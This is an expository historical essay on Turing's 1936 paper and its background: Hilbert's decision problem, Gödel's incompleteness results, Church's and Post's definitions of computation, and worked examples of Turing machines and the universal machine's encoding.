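# Turing's 1936 Theory of Computation and Whether Understanding Machine Intelligence Depended on It

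## The question, and what was known before 1936

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the English mathematician Alan Turing, then 23, gave an exact definition of calculation by rule. He also described a single machine that can do the work of any other, and proved that no such machine can solve certain clearly stated problems. No general-purpose computer existed at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, the paper founded modern computer science, and Turing drew on the same ideas in 1950 when he considered whether machines can think.

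How much did later work on machine intelligence depend on Turing's 1936 results? In particular, could someone who knew only the mathematics and engineering of 1935 have understood that a machine might think, and in what sense?

People had been thinking about mechanical reasoning long before 1936, according to the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1655 that by reasoning he understood computation. Gottfried Leibniz, who demonstrated a calculating machine in 1673, hoped for a method that would let people settle disputes by calculation. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed a programmable calculator, the Analytical Engine. In 1869 the English logician William Stanley Jevons designed a "logic piano", whose user entered premises on a keyboard and saw from lettered strips of wood which combinations of terms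 were consistent with them. Jevons thought this made it evident that machines could replace most of the thought in logical deduction, though his handled only four terms. The American philosopher Charles Peirce sketched electrical switches for "and" and "or" in 1886, but he listed the idea that a machine might take over mathematical reasoning among "logical heresies".

None of these people had the whole of the view that came out of Turing's paper. Call that view the Turing-style understanding. It consists of four claims:

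1. Calculation by following rules has an exact definition.
2. One machine can do the work of all the others.
3. Some functions no machine can compute.
4. One can describe what a machine computes without describing what the machine is made of.

Each claim needs its own test, because a person can hold one without the others. An engineer who builds the same adding machine first in brass and then with electrical relays understands that the sum does not depend on the material, but may never have wondered whether anything cannot be calculated.

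Writers on the subject also tend to confuse three questions: whether the 1936 paper caused later work, whether making or proving a certain statement logically requires the theory, and whether people in fact reached that statement without it.

People can arrive at a statement without the theory needed to prove it. One example is the statement that no general method can sort the provable formulas of logic from the unprovable ones. John von Neumann, a young Hungarian mathematician, suspected this in a 1927 paper but wrote that there was "no clue whatsoever" how to prove it. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy told an audience in 1928 that he expected no such method either. Both remarks appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. Proving the statement required Turing's theory or another that did the same job, and the Princeton logician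 Alonzo Church published a proof a few months before Turing.

### Functions, methods and proofs

A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input, regardless of how anyone works out the output. Doubling, for example, is a function that takes 7 to 14. Someone who adds 7 to itself and someone who multiplies it by 2 compute the same function in different ways. Inputs and outputs need not be numbers. Some formulas of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", are tautologies, meaning that they are true no matter which of their parts are true. One function takes each formula of propositional logic to 1 if it is a tautology and to 0 if it is not.

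A reliable way of finding a function's values is called an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for such a method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it produces the right result after a finite number of steps. A human being can, in principle, carry it out with only pencil and paper. It requires no insight or ingenuity.

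The truth table meets all four conditions. To test "if p then q", a person writes down the four combinations of true and false for p and q and works out the formula for each. The formula is false when p is true and q is false, so the answer is 0. Each extra letter doubles the number of rows, so a formula with 30 letters needs more than a billion. Nobody would finish that by hand, but the conditions set no time limit, so the truth table still counts as an effective method.

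The definition's weakness is its condition about insight, which leaves open what counts as insight. This doesn't matter for truth tables, because everyone who looks at the procedure agrees that it requires no insight.

A formal system applies the same idea to mathematical reasoning. It has a stock of symbols, rules for which strings of symbols count as formulas, a list of axioms, and rules for writing new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules. For example, if P and "if P then Q" are axioms, and a rule allows one to write Q after them, then those three lines are a proof of Q. By 1931, when the Viennese logician Kurt Gödel published *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, mathematicians had recast large parts of their subject in this form. The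 most comprehensive systems were set theory and the *Principia Mathematica* of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell.

Checking a proof in such a system takes no ingenuity, but finding one is harder. A person could write out every possible proof in order of length, and a proof of any provable formula would eventually turn up. But if the formula has no proof, the search never ends, and the searcher can never tell whether it is hopeless or just hasn't gone far enough.

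### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1900 David Hilbert of Göttingen, one of the most influential mathematicians of his generation, presented a list of unsolved problems. In one of them he asked for a process that would determine, in finitely many operations, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In a Zurich lecture in 1917, he called for the study of decidability in general as a new field of research.

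The general problem probably got its German name, *Entscheidungsproblem* or decision problem, from Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann, who lectured on it to the Göttingen Mathematical Society on 10 May 1921. *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem* (Mancosu and Zach, 2015) includes the text. Behmann observed that solving a cubic equation had once taken invention but could now be left to a hired calculator following a known procedure, while proving a theorem still took a lucky idea every time. He argued that formal systems did not change this because their rules, like those of chess, specify which moves are allowed but not which to make. He wanted rules that would let anyone find out by calculation, in finitely many steps, whether a given mathematical statement was correct. He called this "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation", and added in parentheses,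 "Perhaps one can one day even let it be carried out by a machine."

So the idea that a machine might settle any mathematical question existed fifteen years before Turing's paper, but it was undeveloped. Behmann described no machine, and Mancosu and Zach judge that neither his remarks nor his technical results amount to an analysis of what a mechanical procedure is. He was also ambivalent about whether such a machine would be thinking: he would speak of "machine-like thinking", but the whole attraction of the method was that it made thinking in the ordinary sense unnecessary.

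In their 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, for any formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, and they called this the main problem of mathematical logic. First-order logic adds to propositional logic the words "all" and "some" and symbols for properties and relations. A formula is valid if it is true whatever things it is about and whatever its property and relation symbols stand for. For example, "Everything is F or not F" is valid, but "Something is F" is not, because there might be nothing that is F. Gödel proved soon afterwards that the valid formulas are exactly the provable ones, so deciding whether a formula is valid is the same problem as deciding whether it is provable.

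The answer mattered because logicians believed, after Whitehead and Russell's work, that they could express every mathematical statement in logical symbols. A decision method for a strong enough logic would therefore settle whether any given statement was provable. It would also settle whether mathematics was free of contradiction, a worry since the discovery of paradoxes in set theory. To check this, mathematicians would test whether some statement and its negation were both provable.

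Hilbert had reason for optimism, because his circle and others kept finding methods for parts of the problem. One part was formulas that mention only properties, and no relations between things. Suppose a formula mentions the properties red and round. These allow only four kinds of thing: red and round, red only, round only, and neither. Adding a second thing of the same kind doesn't affect whether the formula is true, so if the formula fails anywhere, it fails in some imaginary world of at most four things. With *k* properties the limit is 2^*k* things. There are finitely many such worlds, so checking them all is an effective method. Hilbert and Paul Bernays outlined this argument in lectures in the winter of 1922–23. Leopold Löwenheim and Behmann had solved the same case earlier by other methods.

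The argument fails once formulas include relations. An example is the formula "if everything is smaller than something, and anything smaller than a second thing is also smaller than whatever the second thing is smaller than, then something is smaller than itself." This is true in every finite world, because a chain of ever larger things must eventually return to a thing already in it. It is false of the whole numbers, but checking finite worlds, however many, will never show that it can be false.

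The sceptics had no argument of this kind against Hilbert. Hardy said that mathematicians would have nothing left to do if a mechanical set of rules could solve all their problems, and he called it fortunate that no such rules were to be expected. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert, likewise thought that a decision method would trivialise mathematics. These are reasons to hope that no method exists, but they are not evidence for it.

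### What Gödel proved in 1931

Gödel came nearer. He took a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica*, gave every symbol a number, and combined these into a single number for each string of symbols. In his scheme "not" has the number 5 and an opening bracket has 11, so "not" followed by an opening bracket has the number 2^5 × 3^11, or 5,668,704, and anyone can recover the string by factoring. This turned statements about formulas and proofs into statements about whole numbers, which the system deals with. Gödel then constructed a formula, G, that is true exactly when G has no proof in the system. If G had a proof, it would be false, so a system that proves only truths has no proof of G. G is therefore true, and its negation, being false, has no proof either. In the rigorous version, as Zach explains in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica'*, Gödel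 replaced the assumption about truth with a weaker technical one. He also proved that a system of this kind, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

This ended Hilbert's hope of an arithmetic in which one could prove or refute every statement. It did not obviously affect the decision problem, because a method might still exist for sorting all formulas into the provable, the refutable and those, like G, that are neither. Turing's teacher Max Newman later described the position after 1931 in these terms, and the French logician Jacques Herbrand wrote at the time that a solution looked unlikely but that nobody had proved it impossible.

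According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American logician Martin Davis noted in 1965 that Gödel's theorem is enough to show that first-order logic is undecidable, a consequence that had gone unnoticed for more than thirty years. But someone who had noticed it in 1931 would have ruled out only decision methods of the kind that Gödel's mathematics covered. Nobody yet knew whether there were others.

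### Why nobody could prove that no method exists

A person can show that a method exists by producing it, because others can follow the instructions and see that they work without a definition of "method". Proving that no method exists requires a definition that leaves nothing out, because the claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. A long record of failed attempts does not prove it, and neither does a proof that some particular method fails.

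Mathematicians could already prove that something was impossible when the permitted methods were listed in advance, because they could work out what those methods could achieve. In 1899, for example, Hilbert gave a criterion for which constructions with a compass can also be carried out with only a ruler and a device for copying lengths. The decision problem, however, allowed any method that required no insight, rather than a fixed list.

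An exact definition of "method" also had to cover everything that can be calculated by rule. In the 1920s an obvious candidate was the class now called the primitive recursive functions, which are built up from very simple functions by rules such as computing the value for *n* + 1 from the value for *n*. Addition, multiplication and powers all belong to the class, but in 1928 Ackermann described a function that does not. Repeated addition gives multiplication, repeated multiplication gives powers, repeated powers give towers of powers, and so on without end. Each operation in this series is primitive recursive, but the function that applies the *n*th operation to *n* itself eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. A person could still, in principle, work out each of its values by rule. A proof that no primitive recursive function solves the decision problem would therefore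 have left the problem open, because a method outside the class might still have solved it.

After that, logicians were wary of definitions. Gödel proposed a wider notion of recursion in 1934 but was not convinced that it covered every effective computation. When Church suggested a definition, Gödel regarded it as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote in November 1935. The same uncertainty affected Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *Effective Computation by Human and Machine* points out that a system is formal if one can effectively compute whether a given list of formulas is a proof of a given formula. A theorem about all formal systems therefore needs a general account of effective computation, which Gödel later credited Turing with supplying.

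In the early 1920s the American logician Emil Post devised a general kind of symbol-manipulating system and argued that the decision problem for such systems is unsolvable. He did not extend the argument to first-order logic, and his account of the work was not published until 1965. His work is strong evidence that the mathematics of the time was enough to develop the theory of computation, but it did not influence what his contemporaries understood because they did not know of it.

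Turing met the problem in Newman's Cambridge lectures in the spring of 1935. Some forty years later, Newman recalled explaining a constructive process as a purely mechanical one, and said he might even have told the class that a machine could do it. Behmann had made much the same remark in 1921, but only in parentheses. Turing asked what sort of machine could do this, and began his answer by comparing a person calculating with a device that has finitely many states and works on a paper tape.

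## How Turing defined computation

Turing's machine has an unlimited paper tape divided into squares. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. At any moment the machine is at one square, which Turing called the scanned square, and in one of a finite number of states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing explained the states in a French summary of the paper as different arrangements of the machine's levers and wheels.

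The machine table lists what the machine does next for every combination of its current state and the symbol it is scanning. The machine can print or erase a symbol on the scanned square, move one square left or right, and change state. Apart from the tape and its current state, it keeps no record of what it has done. Church named it the "Turing machine" in *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*.

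The machines in the paper print endless strings of 0s and 1s, which Turing treated as numbers in binary. This is why his title mentions computable numbers, though he pointed out that functions would have done almost as well. A machine that prints the digits of a number also computes the function that takes *n* to the *n*th digit. The digits can also represent answers to yes-or-no questions. If all the formulas of first-order logic were numbered, a machine that printed 1 in the *n*th place when the *n*th formula was provable, and 0 when it was not, would solve the decision problem.

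### The machine that prints 0101...

The machine in Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. It has four states, b, c, e and k, and starts in state b on a blank tape.

| State | Scanned square | What the machine does | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | blank | prints 0, moves right | c |
| c | blank | moves right | e |
| e | blank | prints 1, moves right | k |
| k | blank | moves right | b |

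In state b the machine prints 0 on the first square, moves right and goes into state c. In state c it leaves the second square blank, moves right and goes into state e. In state e it prints 1 on the third square, moves right and goes into state k. In state k it leaves the fourth square blank, moves right and returns to state b. The cycle then repeats from the fifth square, so after eight steps the tape holds 0, blank, 1, blank, 0, blank, 1, blank.

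The blank squares serve no purpose in this example. Turing liked to put digits only on alternate squares because this left room between them for rough notes that a machine could erase later.

Turing also gave a version with a single state by allowing several moves in one step. On a blank square this machine prints 0. On a 0 it moves two squares right and prints 1, and on a 1 it moves two squares right and prints 0. The four-state machine never reads its digits because its state determines what comes next, whereas the one-state machine has to read the last digit. So the same information can be in the state or on the tape, which became important when Turing turned to human calculators.

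To compute some sequences, a machine must look back at what it has printed. Turing's second example is 001011011101111..., in which each run of 1s is one longer than the run before. If a machine with five states never looked back, its state alone would determine its next step, so it would return to an earlier state within five steps and then repeat itself forever. This sequence never settles into a repeating pattern, yet Turing's machine for it has only five states. The machine puts an x beside each 1 in the latest run, goes to the end of the sequence and prints a 1. Then it finds an x, erases it and prints another 1 at the end, and does the same for each remaining x. When no x is left, it prints a 0. A run of three 1s therefore produces a run of four, and the same five states work for runs of any length.

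### What a person does when calculating

Every Turing machine carries out an effective method, because a person could work through its table with pencil and paper. It is harder to establish the converse, that whatever a person can calculate by an effective method, some Turing machine can calculate too. Logicians call this the Church–Turing thesis, and Turing defended it in section 9 of his paper. At that time a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and Turing tried to work out what such a person has to do to calculate anything. He conceded that all arguments of this kind were bound to be "appeals to intuition".

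The person writes symbols on paper. Children do sums on squared paper in two dimensions, but Turing thought everyone would agree that a single line of squares is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his only doctoral student, Robin Gandy, complained that he argued this "much too briefly". In long multiplication, a person looks at the digit directly below another. Copying the page row by row onto a tape puts those two digits a whole row apart, and rows can be any length. A machine can still get from one to the other by marking its place and counting along in small moves; this only takes longer. In 2008, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich raised a more general doubt about whether a string of symbols can represent every elaborate arrangement of data that someone might calculate with. Nobody has found an arrangement that it can't represent.

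The number of different symbols is finite. This rules out packing unlimited information into one mark, for example by drawing a line whose exact length encodes a whole book. Turing argued that if there were infinitely many symbols, some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount, and nobody could tell them apart. He made this precise in a footnote by treating a symbol as the area of ink within a square and defining the distance between two symbols as the work needed to move the ink to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of symbols then contains pairs that are arbitrarily close together. The restriction limits people little, because they can use strings of symbols, as they already do for large numbers. But the analysis leaves out what Gandy called "essentially analogue machines", which work with continuously varying quantities rather than separate symbols.

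There is a limit to how many squares the person can take in at once, so anyone who needs to see more has to look several times. Turing's evidence was that nobody can tell two long rows of 9s apart at a glance if one is a single digit longer. There is also a limit to how far the person can shift attention in one step, so they can't jump straight to any place on an unlimited tape. Turing considered the objection that a mathematician who reads "by Theorem 12" seems to go straight to Theorem 12, however many pages back it is. He replied that this works only for short labels. If a paper cited Theorem 157767733443477, a reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. Finding the theorem is then itself a calculation, made up of small steps that a machine can also carry out.

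In Turing's analysis, a person calculating changes at most one symbol in each elementary step, because any larger change can be divided into separate steps. Gandy pointed out that some machines could change an unlimited number of symbols at once. In 1980 he stated four conditions for this more general kind of machine and proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine that meets them can. The physical Church–Turing thesis concerns whether every physical device meets such conditions, which Turing's analysis of human calculation does not address.

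Turing argued that the number of "states of mind" that matter to the calculation is also finite, for the same reason he gave for symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of distinguishable states might grow towards infinity. This seems a good objection to the claim that a mathematician's whole mental life is finite in this way. It is much weaker against a claim about following instructions, because an effective method is fixed before the person begins and requires no new understanding. Gödel still thought that Turing had correctly defined mechanical procedures.

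Finally, the person's state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step, including the next state of mind. Turing used this rule to replace the vague condition that an effective method requires no insight. It excludes guesses, moods and bright ideas, unless they are already among the finitely many states. Turing also mentioned "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice. These suit the search for proofs in a logical system. But he showed that when each choice is between two options, an ordinary machine can replace a choice machine by trying every possible series of choices.

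A machine can now do the person's work by following a table. Suppose there are ten symbols, three squares in view and 100 states of mind. There are then 1,000 possible views and 100,000 combinations of view and state, so a table with one line for each combination covers everything the person could do. The table doesn't depend on what the states of mind are like or how they arise. Even if minds have remarkable powers, the table can list their effects on the calculation, provided that there are finitely many states and each always leads to the same step when the view is the same. This machine scans three squares at once. An ordinary Turing machine, which scans one, can do the same work by scanning the three squares in succession, using extra states to keep track of what was on them, and making a long move as several short ones.

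Gandy said that Turing had "outlined a proof" of the theorem that, if human calculation has these features, a Turing machine can do any of it. The Church–Turing thesis follows only if human calculation does have them, and no mathematical proof shows this. Turing later wrote of a closely related thesis that "Propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". Commentators also disagree about what kind of claim this premise is. Turing wrote that the justification lay in the limits of human memory, which suggests a fact about people that might not hold for other creatures. Alternatively, the limits may be part of the idea of a method, so that a creature with infinitely many states of mind would not be following instructions.

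### Calculating by proof, and calculating from notes

Turing's other arguments avoid some of these assumptions. One starts from logic rather than from a person calculating. A machine can find every provable formula of first-order logic by working through all possible proofs. Suppose some axioms describe a sequence of 0s and 1s fully enough to prove, for each *n*, either "the *n*th digit is 1" or "the *n*th digit is 0". The machine can then find any digit by listing provable formulas until one of these two appears. Turing also stated the converse, that every sequence a Turing machine can compute has axioms of this kind, so calculating by machine and calculating by proof yield the same sequences.

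In 2013 the philosopher Saul Kripke developed this idea into what he regarded as a possible proof of the Church–Turing thesis. He argued that a calculation is a deduction whose premises are the instructions. If first-order logic can express every mathematical deduction, then Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of each step, and Turing's machine will find it. But this assumption about first-order logic is also unproved, so Kripke's argument still relies on an intuition, though a different one.

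In his remaining argument, Turing removed states of mind. He imagined a person who does only one step of a calculation at a sitting, then leaves and forgets the work. Before leaving, the person must write a note explaining how to do the next step and how to write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape now determine everything that happens, so the note replaces the state of mind. Turing still assumed that logic can express the rule leading from one note and tape to the next. But the argument answers the suspicion that the phrase "state of mind" hides something mysterious. It also shows that a stage in a calculation can be a condition of a brain, a note on paper or a position of levers. This is close to the fourth claim of the Turing-style understanding, that one can describe what a machine computes without describing what it is made of.

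Turing supplemented these arguments with examples. He showed that his machines can compute π, *e* and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

### The other definitions

In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) proposed two exact definitions of his own. He had presented the work to the American Mathematical Society on 19 April 1935, thirteen months before the London Mathematical Society received Turing's paper.

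One of these definitions uses the lambda-calculus, a notation for functions that Church invented and developed with his student Stephen Kleene. Everything in it is a formula, including the numbers. The number 2 is λab.a(a(b)), which means "given *a* and *b*, apply *a* to *b* twice", and 3 means "apply it three times". Calculation consists mostly of substitution. For example, a formula for doubling takes a number *n* and gives "apply *a* to *b* *n* times, and then *n* times more". Applying it to 3 and carrying out the substitutions gives the formula for 6. A function is lambda-definable if some formula turns every input into the right output in this way.

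The other definition is the notion of recursion that Gödel had presented at Princeton in 1934, partly on a suggestion from Herbrand. It uses equations. Write S(*x*) for the number after *x*, so that 2 is S(1). These two equations define a doubling function, *d*:

- *d*(1) = S(1)
- *d*(S(*x*)) = S(S(*d*(*x*)))

Only two steps are allowed: putting a number in place of a variable, and replacing an expression with one that an equation makes equal to it. Putting 1 for *x* in the second equation gives *d*(2) = S(S(*d*(1))). By the first equation, this equals S(S(S(1))), or 4. A function is general recursive if some finite set of equations yields exactly one value for every input. The equations can take any form that achieves this, so the definition includes Ackermann's function, which the older definition excluded.

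Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, came much closer to Turing. He described a worker moving along an endless row of boxes, each of which is empty or contains a single stroke. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left, move one box right, and check whether a box has a mark. The worker follows a numbered list of directions. Suppose that *n* strokes stand to the right of the starting point, and the directions are:

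1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box has a mark, follow direction 1, and if not, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

In Post's model, a worker computes *n* + 1 by walking to the end of a row of *n* strokes and adding one more. The journal received Post's three-page paper in October 1936, and its editor noted that Post had written it entirely independently of Turing's. Post had, however, read and cited Church.

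In the early 1920s, Post had devised what he called "normal systems", which consist of a starting string and rules that remove particular symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. For example, a rule that removes 1b and adds b11 turns 1bb into bb11. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had devised a "complete normal system" that in a sense contained all the others, and he later said that it corresponded to Turing's universal machine. None of this is in the 1936 paper.

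### Why Gödel accepted Turing's definition

All these definitions pick out the same functions. Church and Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions are exactly the general recursive ones. After learning of Church's work, Turing added an appendix, dated 28 August 1936, outlining a proof that his own definition agreed too. He described a machine that evaluates lambda formulas by carrying out all the possible substitutions in turn until it reaches a formula for a number. For the converse, he numbered each complete situation of a machine (its tape, position and state). The machine table then becomes a function from the number of one situation to the number of the next, and Turing stated that this function is lambda-definable. The lambda formula for *n* means "apply *n* times", so applying it to this function gives the machine's situation after *n* steps.

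The agreement is striking because the definitions look so different. Gödel later remarked that computability, unlike provability, does not depend on the choice of formal system. Moving to a stronger system can make more formulas provable, but it never makes more functions computable.

Agreement alone does not show that the definitions include every effective method. The logician Georg Kreisel asked in 1965 what would rule out "a systematic error" that they all share. Gödel expressed doubts about lambda-definability when Church suggested it to him as a definition, probably in 1934. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* suggests that Church stated his thesis in terms of recursive functions because of these doubts. But Gödel had doubts about recursion too. He suggested to Church that it might be possible to state the generally accepted properties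 of effective calculation as axioms and work from those.

Church instead argued that any calculation by an algorithm proceeds one step at a time, and showed that if each step is recursive, then so is the whole function. He took the requirement that each step be effectively calculable to mean that each step is recursive, and commented in a footnote that it was hard to see how else the notion of an algorithm could have an exact meaning. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg has called this interpretation the "stumbling block" in Church's argument. Gandy made the same criticism by imagining that mathematicians might one day discover a new kind of rule, with basic steps that are not recursive.

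Church thought it unlikely that a function could be calculable but not recursive. When the Polish logician Józef Pepis claimed that such functions must exist, Church replied that finding one would mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic". He had good grounds, since no known system of logic could prove all the values of such a function. But this evidence came only from the systems logicians had invented so far, and left open whether they might invent a different one.

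Turing's argument fills this gap. He derived the simplicity of the basic steps from what a person can see, distinguish and keep in mind, rather than assuming that the steps were of some mathematically convenient kind. Gödel had suggested a similar approach to Church, though Turing did not know this. Gödel called Turing's analysis "most satisfactory" and credited him with having "brought us to the right perspective". Church wrote that Turing's definition made the connection with effectiveness "evident immediately", without preliminary theorems, while the other definitions were better suited to work within symbolic logic.

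Post thought that calling Church's proposal a definition concealed a discovery about the limits of human mathematical power, so he preferred "working hypothesis". He planned to describe wider and wider kinds of procedure and show that all of them reduce to his boxes and strokes, until the hypothesis became something like a natural law. Church objected that a hypothesis about effectiveness has no exact meaning if effectiveness has no exact definition. Post's attitude fits the situation before Turing's analysis, when the evidence was a growing list of successes. It still partly applies after that analysis, because Turing's premises about human calculators can themselves be tested.

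### 1936 without Turing

If Turing had never written his paper, mathematicians would still have had the class of computable functions in 1936. Church had already published two definitions of it and a proof that some functions fall outside it, and Post was about to publish a third definition. The three arrived at the same class partly because they were all responding to Gödel's 1931 paper, and Church and Turing were both applying their definitions to Hilbert's decision problem. So two of the four claims in the Turing-style understanding did not depend on Turing, namely that calculation by rule has an exact definition and that some functions cannot be calculated by rule.

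Without Turing's paper, the main loss would have been his argument. The case for Church's definitions would have been that they agreed with each other and that no one had found a counterexample, which had not been enough to convince Gödel. Post's worker is recognisably a person with a pencil, so the idea might have led someone to an analysis like Turing's. Post hoped for "psychological fidelity", but he did not explain why his five acts should be enough, and he did not mention machines in his paper.

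Logicians would also have lost the picture of computation as something that a device does. Formulas and equations do not pass through states as a machine does. Someone could build a machine to carry out Church's substitutions, and Turing's appendix outlines one, but nothing in Church's paper would have prompted a reader to try. By 1937 Church had adopted the picture himself, writing in his review of Post that one could capture the ordinary notion of effectiveness by defining it as computability by a suitably finite machine. However, neither Church's 1936 paper nor Post's contained a single machine that could do the work of all the others.

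## The universal machine

An ordinary Turing machine does one job. The machine that prints 0101... can never print anything else, because its table is fixed. In the middle sections of his paper, Turing described a machine that "can be used to compute any computable sequence". This universal machine also has a fixed table, but its tape starts with a description of the machine it is to simulate. Turing therefore first needed a way to write a machine table on a tape.

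### Turning a machine table into a number

To write a machine's table of rows and columns on a tape, which is a single line of squares, Turing first numbered the states and symbols. In the 0101... machine, states b, c, e and k become states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the blank, the digit 0 and the digit 1 become symbols 0, 1 and 2. He then wrote each state as a D followed by as many As as its number, and each symbol as a D followed by as many Cs as its number. State 2 is DAA, the digit 1 is DCC, and the blank is a D on its own. The letters L, R and N stand for moving left, moving right and not moving.

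The first line of the table covers state b on a blank square. Turing converted the letters to a number by replacing A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, L with 4, R with 5 and N with 6.

| Part of the line | Letters | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In state b | DA | 31 |
| on a blank square | D | 3 |
| print 0 | DC | 32 |
| move right | R | 5 |
| go into state c | DAA | 311 |

The line becomes DADDCRDAA, or 313325311. It needs no spaces, because every state and every symbol starts with a D, so a reader can tell where each part begins.

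In states c and k the machine moves right without printing anything. Turing treated this as printing a blank on a blank square, so that every line has the same five parts. With a semicolon after each line, the whole table is

DADDCRDAA;DAADDRDAAA;DAAADDCCRDAAAA;DAAAADDRDA;

and with 7 for the semicolon it becomes the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Turing named the string of letters the machine's standard description and the number its description number. Gödel had also turned strings of symbols into numbers, but his method required factoring to get the string back. Turing's number is just the table in a different alphabet.

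A machine can have more than one description number. Turing's example adds a line to a machine's table for state b on a square that already holds a 0. This situation never arises, so the machine behaves as before, but its number is eleven digits longer. Each number, however, describes at most one table, so there are no more computable sequences than whole numbers. Most numbers describe no table; 5, for example, encodes only the letter R.

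### How the universal machine works

Turing started from a machine that records another machine's work. After each step, it writes down the other machine's complete situation, meaning everything on the tape, the position of the scanned square and the state. To do this it consults the other machine's rules, which could be written down somewhere inside it. Turing then pointed out that one could replace these rules with those of a different machine. The universal machine is a recording machine of this kind, with the rules on its tape.

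At the start, the universal machine's tape holds a pair of marker symbols, the standard description of the machine to imitate, and a double colon. These letters occupy alternate squares, and the squares between them are for temporary marks. The universal machine writes situations in the same code as the description, with the state just before the scanned symbol. The 0101... machine starts in state b on a blank square, so its starting situation is DAD. The universal machine then repeats the following steps, which Turing set out in a table of its own:

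1. It marks the state and the scanned symbol in the latest situation, here DA and D.
2. It goes through the instructions from last to first, comparing the beginning of each one, letter by letter, with what it has marked. The instructions that begin DAAAAD, DAAAD and DAAD do not match, but the one that begins DAD does.
3. It marks the rest of the matching instruction, DCRDAA, which means "print 0, move right, go into state c".
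4. If the instruction puts a 0 or a 1 on a blank square, it prints that digit at the end of its own tape.
5. It copies the old situation to the end of the tape, making the changes that the instruction requires, and erases its marks. The new situation is DCDAAD: a 0, then a blank square that the machine is scanning in state c.

After four rounds, the part of the tape that follows the description reads

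:DAD:0:DCDAAD:DCDDAAAD:1:DCDDCCDAAAAD:DCDDCCDDAD:

Only the separate digits 0 and 1 count as output, so the universal machine has computed the first two digits of 0101... and will go on to compute the rest.

Every step consists of finding, comparing, copying or erasing symbols, and a machine with a fixed table can do all of these by leaving marks and moving back to them. Turing wrote general routines for these operations and used them throughout the table, much as programmers now use subroutines. The published table contained mistakes. Donald Davies, who later worked with Turing, corrected them and successfully ran a slightly simplified version. Since then Asperti and Ricciotti have designed a different universal machine and proved with a computer proof assistant that it works.

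### What Turing proved

Turing proved that a single machine can print every computable sequence. When the standard description of any machine that computes a sequence is on its tape, this universal machine prints the same sequence. This is a stronger result than saying that every computable sequence has some machine that prints it, which is true by definition. The universal machine is itself a Turing machine, so it has a table and a description number, and another copy of it can imitate it.

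The theorem concerns which sequences a machine can compute. Turing proved nothing about how long the universal machine takes, how much tape it uses or what it would cost to build. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a function counts as computable however long the calculation takes, and the definition assumes unlimited memory.

Turing's construction was very inefficient. In 1,000 steps the 0101... machine uses 1,000 squares. To imitate those steps, the universal machine writes out 1,000 situations in full, most of them longer than the one before, which takes about 880,000 letters. Because it writes only on alternate squares, its tape by then is more than 1.7 million squares long, and it repeatedly returns to the beginning to find its marks. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns gave a much more efficient construction, in which a universal machine with several tapes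 imitates *N* steps of another machine in a number of steps proportional to *N* log *N*. Their result is a separate theorem that does not follow from Turing's.

Turing wrote in 1950 that universal machines make it unnecessary to design new machines for new computing processes, "considerations of speed apart" (quoted in Copeland and Fan, 2023, *Turing and Von Neumann*). Memory is another limit, because any physical machine has a finite amount. In 1948 Turing had described such a machine as a universal machine "with a given storage capacity". It may run out of memory during a calculation that a machine with more memory would finish.

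The theorem also covers only calculation. Given the description of a machine that works out the pattern for a loom, the universal machine will print the pattern, but it can't weave the cloth. It also reproduces failures, so if a machine would go on moving forever without printing another digit, the universal machine imitating it will do the same.

### Why a universal machine seemed impossible

Von Neumann explained Turing's result in a lecture on high-speed computing that he wrote in about 1945. "Common sense might say that a universal machine is impossible," he said, and then called the idea "simple and neat". The historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley published the passage in Communications of the ACM.

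The universal machine has a fixed number of states, but it can imitate Turing machines with any finite number of states. This is counterintuitive because it seems that a machine should not be able to imitate one more complicated than itself, so a machine that could imitate all of them would have to be infinitely complicated.

The universal machine writes the state of the machine it imitates on the tape as a D followed by a row of As, so it doesn't need a state of its own for each of the other machine's states. The row can be as long as necessary, so state 10,000 is a D followed by 10,000 As. Comparing two long rows takes more time than comparing two short ones, but it takes no more states, because the universal machine compares one letter at a time. It handles symbols the same way. Turing also replaced internal states with writing later in the paper, in his argument about the person who calculates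 from notes.

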